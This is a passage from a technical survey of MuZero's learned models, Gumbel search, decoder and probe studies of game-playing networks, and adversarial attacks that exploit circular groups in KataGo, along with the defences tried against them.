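MuZero used 800 simulations per move in the board games, during both training and testing. For each game, DeepMind trained it on a million batches of 2,048 positions, using 1,000 of Google's chips for self-play and 16 for training. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go.

The Go result seems odd at first, since a learned model can at best be as accurate as the rules. MuZero's networks were also smaller, with 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) in $h$ and in $g$, against 20 in AlphaZero's network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the latent states let MuZero reuse earlier computation. AlphaZero evaluates each new board from scratch with 20 blocks. In MuZero, a position three moves deep has passed through 64 blocks, from one use of $h$ and three of $g$, although the last simulation computed only 16 of them. They did not test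 this explanation. If it is right, the gain from deeper processing could hide a loss from an imperfect model.

In a second, more telling experiment, the researchers gave the trained Go programs different amounts of time per move, up to 10 seconds. Training had used about 0.1 seconds per move, so the longest searches were roughly a hundred times larger than those in training, and they followed lines well beyond the five moves covered by the training loss. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero at every search time, whereas it should have fallen behind in longer searches if the model's errors built up badly with depth. This is good evidence that the model stays reliable along the lines a strong search explores. It is much weaker evidence about unlikely moves, because a search guided by a good policy spends little time on them.

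The model did less well in Atari under the same kind of test. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move, improved a little with more, and levelled off at around 100. Much longer searches made it slightly worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero's scores were still the best at the time, and it beat R2D2, a program that learned without a forward model, in 42 of the 57 games. Much of that strength came from the policy, which played well with a single simulation.

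Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes to MuZero by removing parts of it on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, where their full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. They scored each version on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7. Using the full search only to produce training targets raised this to 68.5. Planning helped mostly by improving what the network learned, and searches only two moves deep did surprisingly well, even in Go. A good part of MuZero's success may therefore come from a model that is accurate a few steps ahead.

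### Learning from two simulations

Running 800 simulations for every training move takes a lot of computation, but with few simulations AlphaZero and MuZero can make their policy worse. In an example from Danihelka and colleagues, three moves have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the prior gives an average value of 0.2. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most likely moves will choose one of them and get a value of 0.

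Their remedy, used in Gumbel MuZero and Gumbel AlphaZero, is to choose the moves to examine by a special lottery. The program draws a random number $G(a)$ for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the prior. Taking the single highest total is the same as drawing one move from the prior, and taking the $n$ highest is the same as drawing $n$ different moves. After examining these, the program plays the one with the highest

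$$G(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where $q(a)$ is the value it found and $\sigma$ is an increasing function.

Both steps use the same random numbers, which makes the proof short. Let $a$ be the move with the highest total before the values are added, which is equivalent to an ordinary draw from the prior. If another move $b$ overtakes it, $b$ started with a lower or equal total, so its value must be at least as high. The swap therefore never makes the result worse, provided the values are correct. In the example, the third move is among the two examined about 49% of the time. When it is examined and $\sigma$ is large enough, the program plays it, which earns about 0.49 on average instead of 0.2.

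When it has more simulations, the program starts with up to 16 moves and drops the worse half after each round until one is left. On 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained programs with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and tested all of them with 800. Gumbel MuZero learned with only two simulations, while MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. In a larger experiment on the full 19×19 board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. The change improves how the program uses its model without changing the model. They also mention that MuZero learns faster than AlphaZero on Go but more slowly on chess, so the effect of learning a model on training speed seems to depend on the game.

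### Go and Othello compared

In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) tested that dependence directly by training AlphaZero and MuZero in the same software on 9×9 Go and 8×8 Othello. Each program trained with a small network of three residual blocks, 200 simulations per move and 600,000 self-play games. At 21 points during training, each program played 200 games against a fixed opponent, using 400 simulations per move.

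MuZero and AlphaZero were about equally strong at Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger at Othello. Wu and colleagues suggest that the flips explain the difference. An ordinary Go move only adds one stone, whereas every Othello move also flips at least one disc and often a whole row, so $g$ has more to compute. In the line D3, E3, F2 above, three moves change the colour of four discs. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how accurate the dynamics function was in either game. They also seem to have done only one training run per setting, and their networks were far smaller than DeepMind's, so a larger $g$ might close the gap.

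They ran the Gumbel versions as well, with 2 and 16 simulations:

| Training simulations | 9×9 Go | 8×8 Othello |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (original versions) | About equal | AlphaZero clearly stronger |
| 16 (Gumbel versions) | MuZero stronger | AlphaZero generally stronger |
| 2 (Gumbel versions) | AlphaZero stronger | AlphaZero generally stronger |

Gumbel MuZero with two simulations was the weakest of the six programs on Go, perhaps because the dynamics function learns too little from such small searches. Danihelka and colleagues may have succeeded with two simulations earlier because they trained for up to 800 million positions, far more than 600,000 games on a small board provide.

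Small searches save a great deal of time. In Othello, a round of training took Wu and colleagues about 379 seconds for AlphaZero with 200 simulations and 23 seconds for Gumbel AlphaZero with two simulations. Given equal time, the two programs were about equally strong.

### Longer steps and newer work

A learned forward model can skip moves, which the ordinary rules cannot do. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains $g$ to take a whole sequence of moves, called an option, and return the latent state at the end of it in one call. Another network output proposes the option, extending the sequence as long as the combined probability of the moves stays above one half, up to a set maximum. If each next move has a probability of 0.8, three moves have a combined probability of 0.512 and four have 0.41, so the option stops at three.

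On 26 Atari games, options of up to three moves raised the average score from 923% to 1,054% of the human level, and the average search depth from 14.5 to 20.7. With options of up to six moves, the program searched deeper still but scored slightly lower, at 1,026%. In *Bank Heist*, longer options made the program steadily worse, probably because $g$ had too many sequences to learn. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on Atari and a toy maze, and they propose two-player games as a next step. Forced exchanges in chess seem well suited to options, although each option would have to include the opponent's replies.

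*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the search method. Its experiments with Gumbel AlphaZero on chess and 9×9 Go, at several search sizes, do not test MuZero's learned model. *SkyNet* (2026) adapts MuZero to games with hidden information, such as card games, which the original MuZero does not handle.

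## What MuZero's learned model contains

MuZero trains its forward model only to predict policy, value and reward. A latent state could therefore omit any part of the board that doesn't affect those predictions, such as a black a-pawn that has no bearing on a forced mate. But most stones and pieces affect the result sooner or later, so a model that predicts well might keep nearly the whole board. To find out, researchers train a *decoder*, a network that turns latent states back into boards or screen images.

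Decoding the root state $s^0$ reveals little, because the representation function $h$ computes it from the current board. Later states are more informative, because the dynamics function $g$ computes each one from the previous state and an imagined move, without receiving the resulting board. If a decoder recovers the correct position from $s^5$, $g$ has correctly modelled the effects of five moves.

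### Decoding imagined boards

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* on 9×9 Go, 15×15 Gomoku and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones, and the first to get five in a row wins. Stones never move or leave the board.

The decoder $d$ trained together with the rest of MuZero. For each training position, the loss gained the extra term

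$$\lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^d\left(o_{t+k},\, d(s^k)\right)$$

where $o_{t+k}$ is the true observation $k$ moves later in the game, $l^d$ measures how far the decoded version differs from it, and $\lambda_d$ sets the weight of the term (1 for the board games, 25 for Atari). The networks were far smaller than DeepMind's, with three residual blocks for the board games, and MuZero ran only 16 simulations per move during training.

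The extra term didn't make MuZero weaker. Over 200 games against a version without a decoder, the Go program was 89 Elo stronger (a score of about 62%) and the Gomoku program 49 Elo stronger (about 57%). These gains may be due to chance, because when Guei and colleagues retrained the Go program with eight settings of the extra losses, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no trend. The similar result of Hamrick and colleagues did not cover Go.

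For positions from late in training, the decoder recovered the current Go board accurately. In Gomoku it added a few faint stones on the wrong points, perhaps because the board is larger. Decoded boards in both games were still good after a few imagined moves, but by 20 moves they had blurred, with values between 0 and 1 where the true board has a 0 or a 1. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to reproduce the ball even without any unrolling.

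Guei and colleagues also unrolled $g$ through every move of whole games, starting from the first position. They plotted the decoded boards with principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most. In Go and Gomoku, the path of the decoded boards stayed close to that of the true boards. In Atari, it did so only when the unrolling started five steps earlier, the length used in training. The researchers conclude that $g$ effectively learns the rules of the board games. The plot only weakly supports this, because two paths can look alike in a few dimensions even when several stones are wrong.

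The final network decoded positions from the earliest self-play games much less accurately than those from late games, with several blurred stones in the wrong places. Across 500 early and 500 late games, its errors in observations, latent states, policies and values were also generally larger for the early ones. Both sets of games have the same rules, so a model that had learned them in a general form would track clumsy play as accurately as good play. The network instead seems to have learned rules that work best on familiar positions.

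### What the decoder can prove

The main problem with this experiment is that the decoder's errors also adjusted $h$ and $g$, so training pushed the latent states to hold the board, which ordinary MuZero training does not do directly. In Go, setting the weight $\lambda_d$ below 1 led to misplaced stones around a *ko*, a place where the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. In Breakout, weights up to 15 gave mostly incorrect images, while 25 and above gave much better ones. A lower weight also trains the decoder less, so these comparisons cannot fully separate a poor latent state from a poor decoder.

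Guei and colleagues built the decoder by reversing the order of operations in $h$. The decoder was also a deep network, so it could have computed part of the board itself. For example, it might reconstruct the new board from a latent state that stored only an old board and the moves since then.

Gomoku is an easy test because each move only adds a stone to the board. Go is harder because stones can be captured, but most points still stay the same over five moves. The average error over the whole board can therefore be small even if the model often fails to remove captured stones. A score for captured stones alone would be more convincing, and so would an intervention that removes a stone from the latent state.

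Blocking the decoder's training signal before it reaches the latent states keeps the decoder from shaping them. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compares a MuZero trained this way with one whose decoder could shape the latent states. The comparison used two games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In Chaser, the MuZero with the blocked decoder kept the precise position of the player's character only for the present moment, while the other could still predict it several steps ahead.

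This is the nearest thing to a probe of an unmodified MuZero, and it suggests that a decoder loss can add information that ordinary training leaves out. That information was also useful, since adding the loss raised the average score on new levels across all 16 Procgen games from 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 is the maximum. Anand and colleagues suggest that rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of a complex game that matter for playing it. However, they compared the latent states only by looking at decoded images from two games.

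Nobody appears to have published the same test for a board game. A board-game MuZero might do better, since one stone can decide a Go game and the images contain no scenery to take up the model's capacity. But it is unknown whether DeepMind's chess program, for example, kept every piece in its latent states after five imagined moves.

### Encoded and unrolled states

A decoder can also fail because the same position has two different codes. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found this in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity, and their MuZero used latent states of only four or eight numbers, which are easy to plot.

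The states that $h$ produced formed a bent sheet that largely preserved the grid of positions and velocities. The sheet also reflected how the car can move, so two states with similar positions and velocities were far apart if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other.

de Vries and colleagues then took a successful run and computed its latent states in two ways. They encoded every real state with $h$, and they also encoded only the first state and unrolled $g$ through the same actions. The two paths separated, and $g$ moved into a different region of the latent space. Nothing in MuZero's loss prevents this, as long as the prediction function $f$ gives the right answers in both regions.

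A probe trained only on encoded states could therefore fail on unrolled ones that contain the same information. Guei and colleagues reduced this problem by training their decoder on both kinds, but they unrolled only up to five steps in training. States unrolled for 20 steps were unlike any the decoder was trained on, so some of the blur may come from the decoder rather than the model.

de Vries and colleagues also tested the model without a decoder. They "blindfolded" the program by giving it the real state only at intervals, so that it had to rely on unrolled states in between. In MountainCar, every version still solved the task when given the real state once every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One version, trained with an added loss that pulls the states from $g$ towards those from $h$, still succeeded with gaps of up to 200 steps. These blindfold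 results come from a single run of each version. The added loss also sped up learning in MountainCar but did not help in Cart Pole, where the program must balance a pole on a moving cart.

### Impossible positions in the tree

MuZero's search tree can contain positions that no real game could reach. Guei and colleagues decoded one such tree from Gomoku. The legal positions came out clearly, but placing a stone on an occupied point produced a blurred board, as did playing on after someone had won. The blur after an illegal move is hard to interpret because the decoder learned from real games, which contain no correct board for such a move.

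The values were more reliable than the boards. In one branch of the tree, White also completed a row of five after Black had already won. A program that evaluated only the stones could easily have picked the wrong winner, but MuZero's value still favoured Black, and did so more strongly as the imagined moves continued. The model seems to carry the result forward instead of recomputing it from the board.

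Guei and colleagues measured how long this lasts by unrolling 500 games from late in training for 100 steps past the end of each game. The values stayed close to the true result for about 10 steps, twice the number that MuZero unrolls in training. Positions past the end take up more of the tree as a game nears its finish and as the search gets larger, so if their values were wrong, MuZero might play badly just when it was about to win.

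### When averaging cancels errors

Errors in deeper positions do not always lead to bad moves, because the search ranks moves by averages. Suppose move A leads to a line of four positions, each with a true value of +0.30 for the player choosing. The model's errors grow with depth, from 0.05 to 0.25. In one case they fluctuate between too high and too low, and in the other they are all too high:

| Imagined moves | True value | Fluctuating errors | Shared bias |
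|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

The individual errors are equally large in both cases, but the average is off by only 0.025 in the first and by 0.15 in the second. Suppose that another move, B, has a true value of 0.40 and that the model evaluates it correctly. The search correctly chooses B when the errors fluctuate, but it chooses A when they share a bias. If the model also overrated B by 0.15, B would score 0.55 and the search would choose it. A bias is therefore harmful when it affects some moves more than others.

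More generally, if $n$ values share a bias $b$ and also have independent random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More simulations shrink the second term but not the first. With $\sigma = 0.3$, averaging 100 values reduces the typical random error to 0.03.

Guei and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing averages of $N$ consecutive values from unrolled states with averages of the values MuZero gives when it encodes the true boards. They used $N = 1$, 15 and 30, which in Go and Gomoku match the average depth of a search with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations. In Go, averaging over more values made the error much smaller, which suggests that the errors fluctuated. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, because the unrolled values were consistently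 too high or too low.

These averages follow one line of play at a time, but in a search tree many branches share the same early states. If $s^1$ contains a misplaced stone, the mistake carries over to every position below it, and the errors in their values may all have the same sign. Errors could therefore cancel less in a real tree than the Go result suggests.

Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust the search. An older form of MCTS provably finds the best move as the number of simulations grows, and they point out that this still holds if the average error tends to zero. But they base that condition on their measurements rather than a proof, and the Gomoku error of 0.2 doesn't meet it. Their experiments give a better reason, since more simulations made their programs stronger in both Go and Gomoku. The number of simulations made no difference in Pong, where MuZero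 already scored close to the maximum, and thousands of simulations hurt its play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

The Go result agrees with the findings of Schrittwieser and colleagues, whose much larger MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero in very long searches. Hamrick and colleagues found a similar difference between games. In 9×9 Go, playing from the policy alone cut MuZero's wins against Pachi from 72% to 40%. In most of their other tasks, search during play added little. When they raised the number of simulations to 625 in the seven tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than the normal program's.

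### Moves the program would not play

The Go and Gomoku measurements mostly follow moves from MuZero's own games. A search must also evaluate moves that the program rarely or never plays, since one of them may be better. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on such moves in Cart Pole, Breakout and Lunar Lander, where the program must land a spacecraft. The study trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero for each task.

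They started from a real state, chose a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards that followed with those that the model predicted. (Here $h$ is a number of steps, not the representation function.) The error is

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $\hat{r}$ is the predicted one and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. This leaves out the value from $f$, so a poor value function cannot cause the error.

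Even when MuZero chose the actions, the error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with their length. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to get stronger with training, perhaps because MuZero's play became less varied.

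This can limit how much the program learns from its own search. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were poor at predicting the rewards of the better policies the same program later learned. A search with such a model may give a better plan a low score. Grimm and colleagues had shown that a model can fail if its training leaves out the best policy, and these experiments show the problem in trained programs.

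MuZero's policy prior reduces the harm that model errors do to search. Jinke He and colleagues removed the prior by giving every action the same probability, and they evaluated new states with random play inside the model instead of the value function. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they put the prior back, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the action sequences that the search followed were also smaller with the prior than without it. The prior directs the search to promising moves, as in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is more accurate.

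MuZero's value function, like its forward model, was unreliable for unlikely moves. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a search that tries every move in turn and ignores the prior, and scores collapsed even when this search used the real game instead of the learned model.

Jinke He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model may contribute less through planning than by giving the network a richer way to represent policies and values. That may be true of the tasks they studied, but it fits Go less well, given how much search improved play there.

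Their experiments included no board games, and their measure would not carry over easily. In Go or chess the only reward comes at the end, so a model could predict zero reward for nearly every short sequence and be right. A comparable test would have to check the predicted values or boards after unlikely moves. The nearest evidence comes from Guei and colleagues, who found that both were less accurate for early self-play games. Board games also have far more unlikely sequences for a model to get wrong. The first four stones can be placed on an empty 9×9 Go board in about 40 million ways, and a trained program would play almost none of them. An opponent could choose one on purpose, and Guei and colleagues suggest using decoders to find unfamiliar positions for building such attacks.

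## What Go networks encode and what they misread

A Go network receives the position of every stone as its input, so finding the stones in its activations would reveal little. A better test is to look for derived facts, which follow from the board but take work to compute. The most important one is whether a player can still save a *group*, meaning one or more strings that survive or die together. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, or permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and can't fill either one first.

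### Words from commentators

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human teachers' comments to choose which derived facts to look for in Go networks. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers annotated weaker players' games move by move. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained that term. They did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control.

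The study tested two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played like a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. A probe's score for a word is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above one whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
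|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture of single stones | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from the same network with random weights. The averages were only 0.68 and 0.70. Much of the shortfall comes from the labels, since commentators discuss things that never happened on the board and leave out what any player can see. When Tomlin and colleagues instead wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board, the average scores rose to 0.96 and 0.98.

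Probes decode these rule-based patterns best from early layers and the commentators' terms best from later ones, which suggests that the later layers represent the position more as a teacher would see it. But I would be careful with the individual scores.

A probe can predict "fuseki" by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The imitation network's input already sorts stones by their number of liberties, so it marks every stone in atari. Tomlin and colleagues made no interventions, so their results don't show whether either network uses these concepts to choose moves.

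### KataGo's inputs and training targets

Wu gives KataGo's network several facts that it would otherwise have to compute. Besides the stones and recent moves, its input includes grids that mark every string with exactly one, two or three liberties, every move that the ko rules forbid, and every area provably safe even if its owner never plays there again.

Other grids, computed by ordinary code, mark the stones that a *ladder* can capture. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a string to one liberty, the defender extends it by a stone, and the attacker reduces it again from the other side. The zigzag runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the whole string. But the string escapes if a defending stone, called a ladder breaker, lies in the ladder's path, and this stone may be far away from where the ladder starts.

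KataGo learns to predict the final owner of each point, the final score and the opponent's next move. In two-day training runs, removing the ownership and score targets lowered its strength by 190 Elo, and removing the opponent's move lowered it by 74. Removing the game-specific inputs, along with two small optimisations about passing, lowered it by 161.

A probe for ladders or territory in KataGo would therefore show little, because the network is given ladder information as input and predicts territory as output. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, KataGo's author David Wu describes a more interesting case. Some activations in a small network he had trained looked very much like a map of each side's territory, even though he had trained it only to predict human moves. This observation comes from pictures of the activations, not from measurements.

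### Finding a ladder detector

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, receives no information about ladders or liberties. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* looks for the part of its network that recognises a ladder breaker. The network is convolutional, meaning each layer computes the numbers at a point from the 3×3 block of points around it. Each layer has 256 *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board.

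The researchers built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a breaker stood in the ladder's path. Without one, the policy typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave the move 3.4%. The researchers then used *activation patching*, an intervention that replaces some activations with those from a slightly different input. They ran the network on the board without a breaker, inserted activations from the board with one, and measured

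$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the move's probability. The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of a real breaker.

Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers gave 0.799, which corresponds to a fall from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel gave 0.157. Each "layer" here contains two convolutions, so information can travel only two points per layer, and channel 118 responds to the breaker almost as soon as the information can arrive.

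This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because changing the activations changed the move. It covers only simple ladders running in one of the four diagonal directions, however, and the network has separate machinery for the others. Ladders from real games are harder. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), trained a probe on a smaller convolutional network to predict whether the defender escapes. It was right 59% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of escapes and captures. (The scoring was strict, since an uncertain answer counted as wrong.)

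### Hex: representing a pattern and using it

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compares what a network represents with what the whole program can do, using an AlphaZero program for Hex on a 9×9 board of hexagonal cells. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other tries to connect the left and right. Stones never move or leave the board.

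The basic pattern in Hex is the bridge, two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them that both stones touch. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player takes the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues tested nine such concepts. For each, they made 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes at every layer. As a baseline, they subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on boards whose cells were scrambled in the same way on every board, which keeps the information but removes any meaningful Hex patterns.

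Each concept also had a behavioural test of 100 boards. In a bridge test, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the program loses unless it answers in the other. By the end of training, the program used all the connection patterns to win, and the probes detected them in the network.

The search passed these tests earlier in training than the policy did on its own, and play began to improve before the probe results did. This order makes sense because a search with exact rules can find that one reply wins and another loses without any concept of a bridge, and training then pushes the network towards the search's choice. Lovering and colleagues did not use interventions to test this causal explanation. The tests are also limited, because a program that had learned only to block a nearly finished enemy chain could pass many of them.

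The program did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Even at the end of training, it played in a dead cell in about a quarter of the tests. The probes also detected the concept less clearly. AlphaZero's training doesn't penalize a wasted move when the result is already settled, so it may have done little to teach the network this concept.

### The circular groups

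An attack exposed the most serious gap in a Go network's knowledge. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an *adversary*, a program meant only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, but from games against KataGo instead of against itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

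The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which is close to a technicality of the scoring rules. They blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a string of stones that forms a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

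| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. The adversary is a terrible Go player: it lost to a novice on the research team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo, but exploiting it does not. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

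Other programs share the weakness. Without any retraining, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These are low rates, but a beginner should never beat either program. The expert also beat Leela Zero by hand.

### Why search doesn't rescue it

KataGo's search tracks every simulated stone correctly, but the network evaluates the loop as safe in nearly all the positions the search reaches. The values of these positions therefore share a bias, which averaging can't remove. The search can detect the error by following a line all the way to the capture, but it runs few simulations on moves to which the policy gives low probability.

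Wang and colleagues examined ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to save the loop. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 simulations, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. More search helps, but the adversary can adapt to it. After training against KataGo with deeper search, the adversary completed the capture an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games against a shallower search. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million simulations, even a search of a billion simulations per position found no saving move.

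### Counting round a loop

David Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network can only pass information from point to point, so it might count a string's liberties by adding them up along the way. If a stone's eastern neighbour reports three liberties and the stone has one of its own, it reports four to the west. As a formula, the message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

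$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$ and the sum runs over its other neighbours in the same string.

This works if the string branches like a tree, because each message eventually reaches an end. On a loop, a message keeps going round and counts the same liberties again. If the loop has three liberties, the count is three after one lap and six after two. Programmers make the same mistake when they forget to record which points their code has already visited. Keeping that record takes more of the network's capacity, and Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to encourage it.

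Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea. His best evidence is that breaking the loop removes the misjudgement, even when the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues found the same with very small edits. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop without changing any group's liberties or safety, or the best next move, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board, but they did not change in a control pair where the loop was already broken. These channels clearly respond to loops, but the researchers did not patch them, so they may only reflect an error made earlier in the network.

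KataGo's inputs are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, because they mark any string with three or fewer liberties. The network therefore has the correct count when the danger is greatest. Wu suggests a version that fits better in his later comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. He thinks the network makes the same mistake with eyes. If it counts part of an eye several times round the loop, the group appears to have two eyes, and a group with two eyes is safe however few other liberties it has.

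Whichever count goes wrong, the correct and faulty methods agree on almost every position in ordinary games and differ only on unusual boards. A probe trained on ordinary games could therefore score equally well on a network using either method, and matches against strong opponents might not reveal which one it uses. KataGo can thus be far stronger than any human even if its method of judging whether a group is safe works only for familiar shapes. Wu told Scientific American that the best Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

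### Attempts at a fix

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 simulations per move had won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

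Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can combine information from distant points in a single layer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

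| Defended program | Type of attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Circular group, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Circular group, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
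| Transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position and is therefore illegal. KataGo's input marks the moves that the repetition rule currently forbids, but to avoid this mistake the network has to predict that the rule will forbid the recapture two moves later.

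After the arms race, the final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the separate adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the program used 4,096 simulations. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. But each new adversary found another kind of loop. To a human, the variations look minor and are about equally easy to defend against, so the program seems to have learned a collection of dangerous shapes instead of the general rule.

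The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's theory that blames convolution. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might do better or worse. The transformer played at the level of top humans but still lost to attacks using circular groups. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it. The rarity of large loops in self-play remains a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only opponents with its own weaknesses gets little practice at exploiting them.

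Ju and colleagues had more success with a mixture of the two designs. They compared a network of seven convolutional blocks and three interspersed transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks, both trained on the same million human games. The original adversary played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a circular group. It won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at predicting who would own the stones in the loop, and a probe for ladders reached 80% on it, compared with 59% on the convolutional network.

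That comparison is good evidence that the mixed design represents long shapes better. It is weaker evidence of a lasting defence, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and every earlier defence had looked good until a new adversary was trained against it. In 2026, a major KataGo release added support for transformers, which are generally much stronger than its older networks for the same amount of computation. Their resistance to circular groups needs a separate test, with adversaries trained against these transformer networks.

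## Chess networks: concepts, and look-ahead without search

Researchers have looked in chess networks, as in Go networks, for facts derived from the position. The most interesting of these facts concern future play, because a network that plays well in a single pass, without search, may have learned to look ahead on its own.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

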